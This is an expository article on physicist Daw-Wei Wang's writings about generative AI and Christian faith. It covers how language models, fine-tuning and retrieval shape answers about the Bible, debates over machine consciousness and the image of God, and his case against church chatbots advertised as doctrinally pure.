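# Daw-Wei Wang on artificial intelligence, human nature and Christian faith

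## Who Daw-Wei Wang is and where he writes about AI and faith

Daw-Wei Wang (王道維) is a professor of physics at National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu, Taiwan. A Christian himself, he also writes in Chinese about artificial intelligence, partly for Christian readers. AI raises questions for Christian faith about whether a machine could be conscious or be a person, what is distinctive about human beings, and how churches should use generative AI (programs that produce text or images on request). Wang discusses the last question in a short magazine column, *AI應用於讀經或信仰問答的挑戰* ("The challenges of applying AI to Bible reading or answering questions of faith", 2025).

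### Career and posts

Wang earned his first degree in physics at National Tsing Hua University in 1995 and his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2000, according to Tsing Hua's *Professor Wang, Daw-Wei*. After postdoctoral work at Maryland and Harvard, he returned to Taiwan in 2004. He became an associate professor at Tsing Hua in 2005 and a full professor in 2010.

His field is the theory of condensed matter, the study of how very large numbers of particles behave together. Much of his work concerns "strongly correlated" systems, in which the particles affect one another so much that physicists cannot analyze them one at a time. He has applied this theory to semiconductors, superconductors, and gases of atoms or molecules cooled to just above absolute zero, where quantum effects dominate their behavior.

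In 2018 he started on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs adjust themselves to fit data. With colleagues he has used it to look for young stars in astronomical measurements, to tell the receiving branches of a nerve cell from the sending ones, and to work out the inner structure of collapsing stars from gravitational waves. The university also names law and psychology among his areas of application, though the publication list on his profile has no paper in either. Nor does it have one on language models, the kind of AI that his column is about. (The list stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.)

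He has also directed the university's counselling centre since 2016 and has been vice-director of its centre for the application and development of AI in the humanities and social sciences since 2021. A second staff page, National Tsing Hua University's *王道維*, dates the AI post from September 2016. That is probably a mistake, since the counselling post on the line above has the same date, and the Chinese version of his physics profile, *王道維 教授*, gives September 2021 for the AI post.

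Both profiles list Wang as the current vice-director of the AI centre and director of the counselling centre, but their newest entries are from 2023. He signed the 2025 column as professor of physics and vice-director of the AI centre, so he still held the AI post that spring. It is unclear whether he still directed the counselling centre. Tsing Hua had quoted him as its director when it launched an online course on mental health, but he left that title out of the column, perhaps to save space or because someone else had taken over the job. He does not draw on counselling work in the column, so there is no reason to read his views on faith and AI as a counsellor's views.

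With machine learning, Wang makes the connection himself. In *「AI虛擬知識」才是核心問題,需要改變既有的教育理念* (2024), a blog post on generative AI in education, he compares human students to neural networks. He argues that teachers who fit AI into an existing theory of instruction are like the programmers who once wrote AI as a set of fixed rules. He would rather set up a good environment and a range of material, then let students explore with AI and find out for themselves what they want to pursue. The environment corresponds to the settings an engineer chooses before training, and what changes inside the student corresponds to the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. He cautions that this approach may suit only students who like to learn actively, and that it could turn out badly.

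### The writings

Wang keeps a blog on udn, the site of Taiwan's United Daily News group. His department labels the blog as the place for his non-research articles. All the texts below appeared there, some after or alongside publication elsewhere. Two of them are about AI in general and mention faith briefly or not at all, but they are relevant to how he thinks about it.

- **Between November 2022 and February 2025:** 〈道可道,非神道?──從基督信仰看能言善道的ChatGPT與其對教會的挑戰〉, roughly "The way that can be spoken is not the way of God? The eloquent ChatGPT and its challenge to the church, seen from Christian faith". As the title indicates, it is an essay for church readers on what ChatGPT means for them.
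- **In the same period:** 〈關於「ChatGPT與基督信仰」常見的問題與回應〉, "Common questions about 'ChatGPT and Christian faith', and responses". This is a set of answers for readers with questions on that subject.
- **6 October 2024:** the post on education, whose title means "'AI virtual knowledge' is the core problem, and existing ideas of education need to change". He wrote it with teachers in mind, and it is about students learning with AI.
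- **March 2025:** the column on Bible reading and questions of faith. It ran in the monthly 《航向月刊》, under the heading 國度觀察鏡 ("kingdom observation lens"), and Wang posted it on 25 February. He addresses pastors and ordinary believers, and argues against building an AI that a church advertises as doctrinally pure.
- **12 June 2026:** a Chinese and English version of Amodei's *科技青春期* (2026), with a preface by Wang, for Chinese readers who follow AI. Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, and the essay, "The Adolescence of Technology" in English, is about the risks of powerful AI.

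The first two dates are approximate because they rest on indirect evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Wang cites both essays in the notes to his column. The entry numbers in their web addresses suggest that the essay with the pun is older.

The title puns on the opening line of the *Daodejing*, the founding text of Daoism, 道可道,非常道 ("the *dao* that can be spoken of is not the constant *dao*"). The line already plays on the character 道, which means both "way" and "to speak". Wang replaces 常 ("constant") with 神 ("God") and adds a question mark. For Chinese Christians, 道 also means the "Word", because the standard Chinese Bible uses it in the opening of John's Gospel, "In the beginning was the Word". Wang uses this sense in the column when he writes of practising a faith of 道成肉身, "the Word become flesh". The character appears again in the second half of the title, in 能言善道, an idiom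 for someone who talks well. The title therefore puts a fluent machine beside the Word of God and asks, at least on the surface, whether what can be put into speech is God's word at all.

The preface of June 2026 is the latest of these texts. Wang finds little new in the dangers that Amodei lists, since humanities scholars and science-fiction writers had raised them for years, but he is struck by who is raising them now. He compares Anthropic to someone who shouts that hammers are dangerous while selling the most expensive hammer on the market, and adds that customers want that hammer more than any other. He proposes that researchers at the leading companies sit down with scholars from other fields and people who do practical work, instead of everyone shouting from a distance. He takes the dangers seriously but thinks the proposed safeguards are naive or hard to carry out in full, partly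 for the theological reason that human beings are sinful.

### How a language model answers a question about the Bible

In the column Wang mentions language models, fine-tuning and retrieval but doesn't explain them, and his argument is hard to judge without knowing roughly what they do. A Bible passage that he put to ChatGPT himself can illustrate them. In 2 Kings 4:1–7 a prophet's widow is in debt, and the creditor is coming to take her two sons as slaves. All she has in the house is a jar of oil. The prophet Elisha tells her to borrow as many empty jars as she can from her neighbours and pour the oil into them. The oil keeps flowing until the last jar is full. She sells it, pays the debt and lives with her sons on what remains.

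Suppose a reader types: why did the oil stop?

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can continue or answer text. ChatGPT runs on one. The program cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A neural network then combines these lists, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

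In symbols, if $q$ is the question, $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, the probability of a particular answer is

$$P_\theta(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and what the program has written so far. If the answer so far is "The oil stopped because", the next word might be "there" with probability 0.5 (there were no more jars), "God" with probability 0.1 (God gives what people need) or "her" with probability 0.05 (her faith reached only that far). These figures are made up, but they show how the same program can contain several interpretations at once, and an early word can commit the rest of the answer to one of them.

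The parameters come from training. The computer goes through an enormous collection of text, predicts each next token and slightly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which is why ChatGPT answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions. For mathematics and programming, they can also train on problems where software checks the result, which has helped make recent models very strong in those fields. No such software exists for checking why the oil stopped. The text supports the answer "there were no more jars", but what that detail means for a believer is a matter of interpretation.

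The answer a Bible reader gets therefore depends on the wording of the question, because $q$ appears in every factor of the formula. If the reader adds "explain this to a charismatic prayer group", the word "her" may well become more likely. Training also leads the model to produce probable text, which is often true but not guaranteed to be. Wang makes a similar point about education, where he calls the output "AI virtual knowledge". He writes that AI can help with ideas and save a great deal of mechanical work, but cannot guarantee that its content is correct. Models have improved a lot since he wrote that in 2024, but they still cannot guarantee correctness.

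**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A church might have two thousand sermons on file, in which the preachers nearly always treat the widow's jars as a measure of her faith. If the church's engineers continue the training on these sermons, the parameters change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the probability of "her" might rise from 0.05 to 0.4. A member who asks about the oil then gets the church's interpretation without having asked for it, probably in something like the preachers' tone. The model can still produce the other interpretations, but they are less likely to come up. Nothing in the answer shows which sermon it came from, and the engineers themselves would have trouble tracing it.

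**Retrieval-augmented generation** leaves the parameters alone. The model first gets passages from a chosen collection and then answers from them. To prepare, engineers cut the collection (commentaries, say, or a catechism) into short passages, and a program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the reader's question and fetches the few passages that lie closest. The software pastes these in front of the question, and the model produces its answer as before, now from

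$$P_\theta(y \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, q),$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the fetched passages. The answer can name the commentary it draws on, so the reader can go and check. The church can also replace a book in the collection without training anything. Chatbots that search the web before answering work on the same principle, with the web as the collection.

Retrieval can introduce its own errors. The Bible has another story about a prophet, a poor widow and a jar of oil, in 1 Kings 17, where the oil does not run out. A search could easily fetch a commentary on that story instead, and the model might then fluently explain why the oil never stopped. The model can also answer from its training rather than from the fetched passages. Even when the search works perfectly, the answers will lean towards the views in the collection, so if every commentary comes from one denomination, most of the answers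 will reflect that denomination's views.

Wang has used a simpler way to steer a model in his own classroom. In autumn 2023, students in his general physics course got an AI teaching assistant, 小TAI, which ran on ChatGPT-4. National Tsing Hua University (2023) reported that the developers shaped it with a system prompt, standing instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. A master's student gave it the character of a cheerful third-year undergraduate. When a student asked whether it had an Instagram account, its reply led back to physics. A church could do the same with a page of instructions about doctrine, which would change the text the model works from but not its parameters.

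Wang worries about faith tools built with the two more expensive methods, fine-tuning and retrieval. He expects churches and denominations with ample resources to use one of these on their own material and call the output pure.

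## Whether AI could be a conscious person, and what is particular to human beings

People who ask whether a chatbot is "really someone" are usually asking several questions at once. One is whether it understands what it writes. Another is whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. They may also be asking whether it is a person, who can have relationships, bear responsibility and be owed respect. These questions can have different answers. A dog has experiences but cannot explain a psalm, and a company can own property as a legal person although nobody thinks it feels anything.

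Wang does not directly address these questions in his 2025 column. He calls AI a tool and leaves reflection and practice to the believer. The discussion below draws on that column, a 2023 talk and a July 2026 post. It does not draw on his two earlier essays on ChatGPT and faith, where he may well answer these questions directly.

A recent case from Taiwan makes these questions concrete. The Gospel Herald reporter 田偉 (2026), in *四千頁靈修筆記藉AI化身牧養助手*, describes how the preacher Zou Wenbo (鄒文博) built a "digital double" of himself. Zou had written devotional notes and sermons every morning for five years, filling more than four thousand pages. He turned them into a database and connected it to the group chat of the nearly fifty church members he looks after with his wife, Hu Xiaowei (胡筱薇), who heads a university department of computing and data science. When a member writes about a quarrel at home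 or a setback at work, the program replies with fitting Bible passages, prayers and stories from the notes.

Early in 2026 Zou needed it himself. His grandmother was dying and had not come to believe. On the way to the hospital he blamed himself for that, doubted his worth as a preacher, and opened the program for help. Suppose that it answered with something he had written two years before about God's patience with a stubborn family, added a short prayer, and got both exactly right. (The reply is invented, but a program like this could easily produce it.)

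### Does the program understand?

Wang comes closest to this question in *從物理課的虛擬助教到人社領域的指令工程*, his slides for a 2023 conference talk on teaching with AI. He defines "AI virtual knowledge" there as text from a language model that people can consult and use after they type in a question and fill in suitable presuppositions of their own to make sense of it. The definition contains a small argument about understanding, though Wang does not spell it out:

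1. A model's text becomes usable only when someone fills in what it takes for granted.
2. The reader does the filling in.
3. So at least part of the understanding in the exchange belongs to the reader.

Zou's case fits this well. He knows which family is meant, what his grandmother was like and why the word "patience" hurts, and he wrote the sentence himself. But the conclusion is weaker than it may look, because readers also fill in presuppositions when they get a letter from a friend, and nobody infers that the friend didn't understand the letter. The argument attributes part of the understanding to the human being but doesn't establish whether the machine has any.

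Wang's later work also makes it harder to leave all the interpreting to the reader. *讀伴* (2026) presents an AI reading companion for humanities students, which came out three years after his group's physics assistant. When a student or teacher uploads a text, the program analyses its figures of speech, plot, form of argument and ideology in the background, using a scheme from Hayden White, a theorist of historical writing. It starts a conversation only after this analysis.

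His sample, which would be good work from a student, is the program's analysis of the "Biography of Bo Yi" by the Han-dynasty historian Sima Qian. Bo Yi and his brother starved to death for their principles, while a notorious robber lived to old age, and Sima Qian wonders whether Heaven is just. In the program's analysis, his admission that he is deeply perplexed reveals a gap between the narrator's own voice and the received doctrine, and the refusal of a general law of reward protects a moral sensitivity to innocent suffering.

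People chose the scheme, and teachers can correct the result, but the program connects a phrase to the argument of a whole text and draws a consequence from it. If understanding means explaining a text, drawing the right inferences and applying it to a new case, then good models in 2026 understand a great deal, though they sometimes fail. Anyone who denies this must mean something else by "understanding", usually experience.

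Wang doesn't need to deny it. He hides the analysis from students so that ready-made ideas won't get in the way of their own judgment, and he would have the same reason to hide it if it were brilliant. His argument in the post runs roughly as follows:

1. In the humanities, the point of learning is often the student's own course of thinking and feeling, and the answer matters less.
2. That course depends on the student's culture, social setting and personal experience.
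3. So a program that hands over a summary leaves the learning undone, even when the summary is right.

The argument doesn't depend on the limits of chatbots when Wang wrote, so better models don't undermine it. It also applies to the column, where Wang grants that AI has rich knowledge and is trained on far more data than any single church has. He wants believers to use that knowledge to learn what people such as terminal cancer patients need, and then to go and live out their faith among them, which AI cannot do for them.

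This is limited as an account of what is particular to human beings, though. A human teacher cannot do a student's thinking either, and a pastor cannot do a parishioner's believing. Wang identifies work that nobody can hand over to anyone else. That is a good reason not to hand it to a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine lacks something the teacher and the pastor have.

Wang distinguishes people from machines a little more sharply in the 2023 slides. He writes that machine learning optimises a task from end to end, while education is directed at persons, and he calls the two almost contradictory. This contrast is mostly about aims. An engineer can measure whether a task was done, but a student who hands in a perfect essay may have learned nothing. The contrast does little to define what a person is, and Wang also compares students to neural networks in his 2024 post on education.

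### Does it have experiences?

Fitting words are poor evidence that a program has feelings. Zou's program can produce the language of grief because its underlying model was trained on the writing of people who grieved, and because Zou's notes record his own life. It would probably write much the same sentences whether or not it felt anything, so they don't show that someone is grieving with Zou. A chatbot's polite statement that it has no feelings doesn't settle the matter either, since developers can train a model to say that too.

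Some Christians rule out machine consciousness altogether. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026) reports his view that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, and his warning that the technology has revived an old human urge to "play God". The headline omits the words "in the way humans are", but they matter because one could agree with Samuel and still think that a machine might have experiences of some other kind, as a bat does.

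The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that a machine might be conscious. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he imagines replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. The person goes on talking and acting as before. Chalmers finds it implausible that experience would fade during the operation while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed, so he concludes that experience depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Someone who believes that God gives each human being a soul can deny that the right organisation is enough for experience. Even if Chalmers is right, the thought experiment concerns a machine organised like a brain, which a language model is not. It would show that conscious machines are possible in principle, but not whether Zou's program is conscious.

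Most of what Wang recommends does not depend on whether AI could be conscious. A student should do the reading whether or not the assistant feels anything. But his use of the word "tool" does depend on it. If a chatbot could suffer, calling it a tool for enriching faith would sound rather callous, and believers would have to ask what they owed it as well as what it did for them. Wang assumes that they owe it nothing, which is reasonable for the chatbots he was writing about, but he does not argue for it.

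### Is it a person, and does it bear the image of God?

Christian accounts of what is special about human beings usually start from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes humans in his own image and tells them to rule over the other creatures. The chapter doesn't define this image. Some readers take it to be a capacity, such as reason, others the task of ruling or caring for the world, and still others relationship, above all with God.

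The theologian Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a move from the first of these towards the other two. Research on evolution and the mind had made human beings look less distinctive, and theologians responded by placing the image in the divine mandate, or in people's personal relationships with God and one another. The capacity reading therefore faced difficulties well before ChatGPT. Machines add to them because they are good at reasoning in words, which animals do badly.

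The capacity reading also has a moral problem. Lumbreras (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, points out that people have drawn on the doctrine to defend human rights and the dignity of every person. If the image were reasoning ability, Zou's grandmother on her deathbed would have less of it than her grandson's phone. Hardly any Christian would accept that, which suggests that their defense of human dignity never depended on reasoning ability.

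The task reading holds up better if the image of God lies in being appointed to manage the world, rather than in being good at it. If it lay in skill, software that runs a power grid or a warehouse would be a competitor, and Hu points out that AI agents now carry out tasks on their own once someone authorises them. But a deputy who does the job better than the appointed minister does not become the minister, and the minister still has to answer for the result. Hu says something close to this when she tells Christians that they are holding the steering wheel.

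If relationship is what is particular to human beings, AI challenges only the part about relating to other people. Zou's program converses with dozens of people, some of them in distress, and it may well answer faster and more patiently than he does. If relating to other people means no more than that, machines can already do it. Whether there is anyone there to relate to depends on whether the program has experiences. No benchmark can measure a relationship with God, so new models cannot refute this reading, but nobody can use it to test a machine either.

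The same three ideas turn up among engineers. Herzfeld, in *Creating in Our Own Image*, a paper she gave in 2000, finds a "remarkable convergence" between twentieth-century readings of the image of God and approaches to building AI. The three ideas might correspond to three approaches: early programmers tried to capture reason in logical rules, others cared only whether a machine got a job done, and Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could hold a conversation. Dorobantu makes a related suggestion in the title of another paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*. AI has been a useful test for ideas about the image of God, at least, because a program that reasons well but doesn't seem like a person to most believers is a counterexample to the idea that reason makes the person.

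*AI給資訊，聖靈給光照 吳榮滁牧師談AI時代的讀經與釋經* (田偉, 2026) reports a talk in California by Wu Rongchu (吳榮滁), a pastor with a doctorate in biblical interpretation. Wu described human life as four relationships: with God, other people, the created world and oneself. He said that AI has great computing power but none of these relationships, and neither the personhood nor the image that God gives, so its handling of biblical information is not the same as a person's understanding of the Bible. His word for personhood, 位格, is also the Chinese term for the persons of the Trinity, so he is claiming much more than that AI lacks a personality.

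His premise about the four relationships needs more defence than he gives it. A program that answers church members and carries out tasks has some dealings with people and with the world. Wu can reply that dealings are not relationships unless there is a self to have them, but that claim seems to need its own argument, because it brings back the question about experience. For the relationship with God, he relies on the doctrine that God gave the image to human beings and that nothing in scripture extends it to machines. Readers who share the doctrine have a reason to agree with him that doesn't depend on how good chatbots become.

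Wu also says that AI has no illumination from the Holy Spirit, by which he means the help that lets a believer grasp a text as addressed to them. He recalls that before his conversion, in his fourth year at university, he enjoyed Judges and Kings as if they were martial-arts novels. Afterwards the same passages meant something entirely different to him. This example shows a difference between believers and unbelievers. Before his conversion, Wu already had all four human relationships, or at least the capacity for them, and on his own view he already bore God's image. Lack of illumination therefore cannot be what makes a machine a non-person.

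Wang does not mention the image of God in the column. The reading of that image as relationship suits him best, since he cares about whether believers draw near to the people they serve and is untroubled by machines that know more than believers do. His phrase about practising the faith of the Word become flesh also fits this reading. One could argue from it that God came in a body, that care for the dying needs a body in the room, and that a chatbot has none. Wang doesn't make this argument, which robots would complicate, and it would go too far to credit him with a doctrine.

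His language about machines is also looser than Wu's. He hopes that reading with his AI companion will be a journey of the student's own on which "someone walks alongside" (有人同行). This is an ordinary Chinese way of saying that one has company, and he probably means nothing metaphysical by it. Hu is stricter, and says that AI can never love, pray or keep company in our place. Zou designed his program accordingly. It gives a first reply in words he wrote, and includes a way for members who need more than fitting words to reach him directly.

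## Why Wang opposes a doctrinally pure AI, and how he wants believers to use AI

Wang begins his 2025 column by welcoming AI that helps a church with word processing, translation, course planning and posters, which can save its staff a good deal of work. He is warier of what he calls faith question-answering AI (信仰問答AI), which explains scripture or answers questions of faith. He thinks ordinary chatbots already handle basic questions of this kind well enough. But many pastors want a model with what Wang calls doctrinal purity (信仰純正性), one that keeps to what they regard as sound teaching, so that members don't pick up errors from a general model. Wang argues that an AI advertised as doctrinally pure could cause more serious problems than those errors.

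SermonAudio's *Theology AI*, an undated podcast episode, discusses an example of such advertising, a Christian website that publishes articles from a "theology AI". According to the episode's description, the AI's answers supposedly rest entirely on God's Word and even give "the meaning God Himself intended". The podcasters object that no such AI can be neutral, and that it reinforces one theological system when people should be learning to read the Bible.

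### Answers that change with the question

Wang's first reason has the heading "AI is easily made absolute" (AI易被絕對化), but the text under it is about how unstable the answers are. He says that a good answer to a question of faith, unlike an answer to an objective question in science, depends heavily on the situation and on the background of the person asking. A chatbot's answer also changes with the wording of the prompt and may strengthen the user's existing bias, so nobody can vouch for its purity in any simple way. The heading implies that if a church vouches for it anyway, members will take the chatbot's answer to one wording of a question as the answer of the faith.

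Cai Chunxi (蔡春曦), who runs a Bible-teaching network, has seen this in his own research, as 田偉 reports. Scholars who accept the exodus from Egypt as history disagree about its date, and Cai notes that AI will argue for the early date or, on request, defend the late one and rebut the early one. When he asked about a point of historical geography, the AI used background he had given it earlier and attributed an invented statement to his old seminary teacher. Cai knew the teacher's work and challenged the statement, and the AI then admitted the error. A church member would probably have been impressed. This effect is worse than the one Wang describes, because the user's background made a false answer more convincing.

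People would understand even a fixed answer differently. Lu Yougong (盧有恭), research director at a seminary for Christian education, gives an example that 田偉 also reports. A chatbot's advice on forgiveness is to let go of hatred and seek reconciliation, but to keep safe boundaries and get help from mature believers. Some people notice "reconciliation" and others notice "boundaries". Even if a church approved that reply in advance, it could not control what a member with a violent husband takes from it.

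Some questions of faith have much steadier answers than this. The Nicene Creed, which most churches accept, says the Son of God was "begotten, not made". An engineer could ask a church's model about that in five hundred different wordings and count the wrong answers. If there were none, the church could fairly call its model reliable on that point. Wang's argument is stronger for questions like why the widow's oil stopped or whether someone should go back to a spouse. It also doesn't count against a modest label such as "answers according to the Westminster Confession", which names the tradition and leaves open whether it is right.

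### Believers who lean on the answer

Wang writes that most believers today know what they believe but not why, and that they easily follow slogans. If they get an AI that is supposed to be pure, he says, they will rely on its quick answers, and their 信仰思辨力 (ability to reason about faith) will weaken further. By this term he means being able to say why one believes something and to weigh other readings of it. He gives no evidence for either claim. The first is an impression, though many pastors would probably share it.

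There is good evidence from mathematics teaching that quick answers can weaken learning. Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and the rest with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised marks by 48 percent and the hinting one by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books, and did not notice that they had learned less. Those who had used the hinting version did about as well as the book group.

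The experiment studied school pupils doing mathematics with a model from 2023, so its figures won't carry over to Bible study, though the mechanism might. If it does, it supports Wang's fear of dependence but weakens his use of that fear against church-built tools in particular. The general chatbot did the damage. The researchers had given the harmless version teachers' solutions, notes on common mistakes and an instruction not to give the answer away, and a church could build something similar for its catechism class. To single out the "pure" AI, Wang must also show that the word "pure" makes people trust a program more, which is plausible but was not tested in the experiment.

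Xie Mushui (謝木水), a former head of Singapore Bible College, would say it hardly matters whether an AI is labelled doctrinally pure. In a talk that 田偉 reports, he imagines someone who hires a fitness trainer and drinks tea while the trainer does fifty push-ups. Only the trainer gets stronger. Xie says that believers likewise cannot outsource reading the Bible, praying and meeting other believers to AI. On this view, a sound answer does a believer as little good as a doubtful one if it replaces the effort. Wang could accept all of this, but it makes his objection to doctrinal purity look like part of a broader objection to shortcuts.

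### Churches that shut others out

Wang's remaining reason is about power. When well-funded churches build a "pure" AI from their own material, they exclude traditions they don't accept and call this protecting believers. Wang thinks such an AI will also deliberately conceal the church's failings.

Suppose a church has preached obedience to its leaders for thirty years and has handled two complaints about a pastor badly. A model fine-tuned on its sermons would probably advise a third complainant to forgive and keep quiet. A small church that uploads the only sermons it has will get much the same result without planning to, so Wang's argument doesn't need the word "deliberately", and intent is harder to show.

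However, general models have a standpoint too. The pastor Huang Chia-Sheng (黃嘉生), who worked at NASA in Houston for about fifteen years before entering the ministry, makes this point in an interview that the Gospel Herald reported in September 2026. He describes a pastor who spends Saturday on visits and meetings, remembers the sermon late in the evening, and types its title into a chatbot without knowing which school of thought the result comes from. Huang says that AI learns mostly from secular sources, which may conflict with Christian theology. Wang trusts the variety of the data, but a model trained on thousands of traditions can still answer by default in the manner its developers rewarded.

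Huang's remedy is to tell the AI who you are, what position you hold and which school you belong to, and to name the documents it should rely on. Each time it makes a mistake, he adds the mistake to his rules. He admits that this is slow and inconvenient. It is technically close to what Wang fears, since it narrows the model to chosen sources. But Huang does the narrowing himself, knows what he left out and can undo it in the next conversation, whereas with a church's "pure" AI somebody else has already done it for the member. Huang therefore gives a good reason to be as suspicious of a general chatbot as of a denominational one, but he does little to defend the denominational one.

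Huang also hopes that every church and seminary will one day have its own "sovereign AI", and has set one up at home. His reason is confidentiality. What people type into a commercial chatbot goes to the company's servers, and a church may not want its members' troubles there. A church can keep them on its own computer without claiming anything about doctrine, so Huang's proposal differs from the doctrinally pure AI that Wang opposes.

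Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, is more hopeful about fine-tuning than Wang. Tang thinks religions built on scriptures, catechisms and interpretations suit a reasoning model well and need "focused fine-tuning and evaluation" that involves civil society, including religious evaluation. Outside evaluation would partly address Wang's worry, although a church with something to hide would probably not invite it. If Methodists could test a Baptist model and publish what it got wrong about Methodists, the Baptists would find it harder to exclude them unnoticed.

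### What the afterword allows

In an afterword, Wang narrows his position considerably. He favours more AI tools for pastoral care and the life of faith, in many different versions. He rejects stressing the purity of such a tool in order to exclude particular denominations or theological views.

田偉 writes that Zou Wenbo opened his digital double on the way to his dying grandmother, and it found a question he had written down years before: if Judas betrayed Jesus, did the salvation of the cross fail? Zou concluded that saving people is up to God and doesn't depend on a preacher's success. At the hospital, he told his grandmother about Christ, asked whether he could baptize her, and then baptized her.

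This tool is surely compatible with the afterword. It draws on one man's notes, which is narrower than any denomination's library, but nothing in the report suggests that Zou advertises it as pure or uses it against other churches. Members also know whose notes they are. Wang's worry about dependence still applies. A woman who has just quarrelled with her husband gets a Bible passage and a prayer within seconds, in the words of a preacher she trusts, and may well accept them more readily than anything from a product that calls itself pure. She is protected mostly by the group's small size, which lets her ask Zou on Sunday whether he still thinks what he wrote three years ago, as she could not with an app that has a hundred thousand users.

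Wu Rongchu, the biblical scholar who denies that AI bears God's image, has built a tool that is harder to classify. He calls ordinary chatbots a "laissez-faire mode" and wants a "regulated mode", which he also calls a "sacred algorithm" (神聖算法). As 田偉 describes it, the tool puts guardrails for text, context and classification around a general model so that it makes up less. Wu lists eight kinds of context for readers to consider, including grammar, genre, historical background and the history of redemption that runs through the whole Bible. Careful readers of most traditions would accept nearly all of these. But Reformed theologians place particular emphasis on the history of redemption, as has long been the case at Westminster Theological Seminary, where Wu took his doctorate. Wang would probably welcome the tool but prefer a different name for it.

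### Four readings of the widow's oil

Wang suggests that believers ask an AI for several interpretations of a Bible passage rather than one pure answer. The interpretations would come from different theological camps, such as fundamentalist, charismatic, evangelical and liberal, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Wang uses the story of the widow's oil as his example. The table gives an invented example of what an AI might produce.

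| Camp | Reading | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist (scripture is free of error, including in its history) | The miracle happened as told. God rewarded the widow's exact obedience to his prophet. | Stays close to the events of the story | Has little to say about why she was in debt |
| Charismatic (the Spirit still works miracles) | God fills as much room as people make for him, so bring more jars. | Elisha does tell her to borrow "not a few" | A poor believer may conclude that her poverty is her own fault |
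| Evangelical (conversion and the authority of the Bible come first) | God pays a debt that she could not, as Christ later does for sinners. | Connects the story with the rest of the Bible | Her debt is money, and the passage has nothing about sin |
| Liberal (the Bible needs historical criticism) | The prophet takes the side of a family facing debt slavery, and the neighbours help with their jars. | Takes the creditor seriously | Without the miracle, it is unclear who paid him |

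With this in front of them, readers can check the passage themselves. The oil stops when the widow's son tells her that there are no more jars, and Elisha never reproaches her for borrowing too few. Someone who has heard for years that the jars measure her faith may notice this for the first time, which is the sort of reflection Wang hopes for. She may still decide that her preacher was right, because "not a few" does make the number of jars partly her choice, but either way she now has a reason for her view.

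Wang's four camps overlap, since many charismatics are also evangelicals, and they leave out Catholic and Orthodox readers, though he offers the four only as examples. Lu warns of "theological flattening" (神學平坦化), in which AI blends the views of different traditions into one answer and loses important differences. Asking for each camp's view separately is a sensible defence against that, but it could still produce four caricatures, and the model's own standpoint may still affect what it presents as a weakness. It would help to have the model criticize each camp from the standpoint of the other three.

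Models also don't represent every tradition equally accurately. Atif, Askarbekuly, Darwish and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, asked language models for Islamic legal rulings according to each of the four main Sunni schools, in English and in Arabic, and checked whether the models declined to answer when they should. Accuracy varied considerably with the model, the school and the language. GPT-4o got the most right, and every model did worse in Arabic. Newer models have probably improved, and a ruling is easier to mark than an interpretation of a story. Still, the study weakens Wang's assumption that users can get the variety in the data by asking for it. A reader may get four equally fluent interpretations that don't reflect equally well what the people who hold them believe. It would also be worth checking whether the Chinese answers are as good as the English ones.

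A tired believer can also accept four ready-made readings as passively as one. Wang's later work suggests that he sees this danger. His reading companion of 2026 keeps its analysis hidden and lets the student choose whether it acts as a guide, a critic or a fellow explorer. The student can follow side questions and ends with notes on the discussion's questions, ideas and unresolved points. By that standard, a table of four readings with their strengths and weaknesses already filled in leaves the believer rather too little to work out.

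Xie avoids this by having students first study a passage on their own for a fixed time, asking who, what, when, where, why and how. Only then do they use AI to fill gaps. He prepares sermons in the same order, outlining the text, its theology, its application and the sermon itself before he opens the AI. Wang's proposal could include the same step without losing anything. A reader of 2 Kings 4 could take five minutes to write down why she thinks the oil stopped before asking for anyone else's view.

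Wu's objection is more fundamental. He recalls that before AI, believers who met a difficult passage looked in books, prayed, went to a Bible study, or asked a group leader or an elder. This was slow, but they could retrace how they had reached an answer. Now someone can ask only the AI and accept its answer. Wu calls this 算法私有化, roughly "privatization by algorithm", and considers it a serious crisis because it moves the judgment about scripture from the church to the individual. Asking for four readings does not solve this problem, and may even leave the lone reader with more to decide.

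But a whole community can be wrong, and members of a Bible study in a charismatic church will seldom hear the liberal case from anyone who believes it. Wang's method could supply that case for the group to debate. Wu himself allows for this. When a Sunday school teacher asked him how people with little training should use AI, he advised them to keep asking questions and to look up where scholars disagree. He added that a teacher who can't answer a pupil's question should admit it and suggest looking it up together.

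### People outside one's own circle

Wang's other proposal is that believers ask AI to turn a Bible passage into advice for particular people, such as schoolchildren or homemakers. His example is the Beatitudes, the sayings in which Jesus calls the poor in spirit, the mourning and the meek blessed. "Blessed are those who mourn" should be applied differently for a child whose dog has died than for a man with two months to live. Wang also wants believers to learn from AI about the needs of people outside their comfort zone, such as sexual minorities and patients with terminal cancer.

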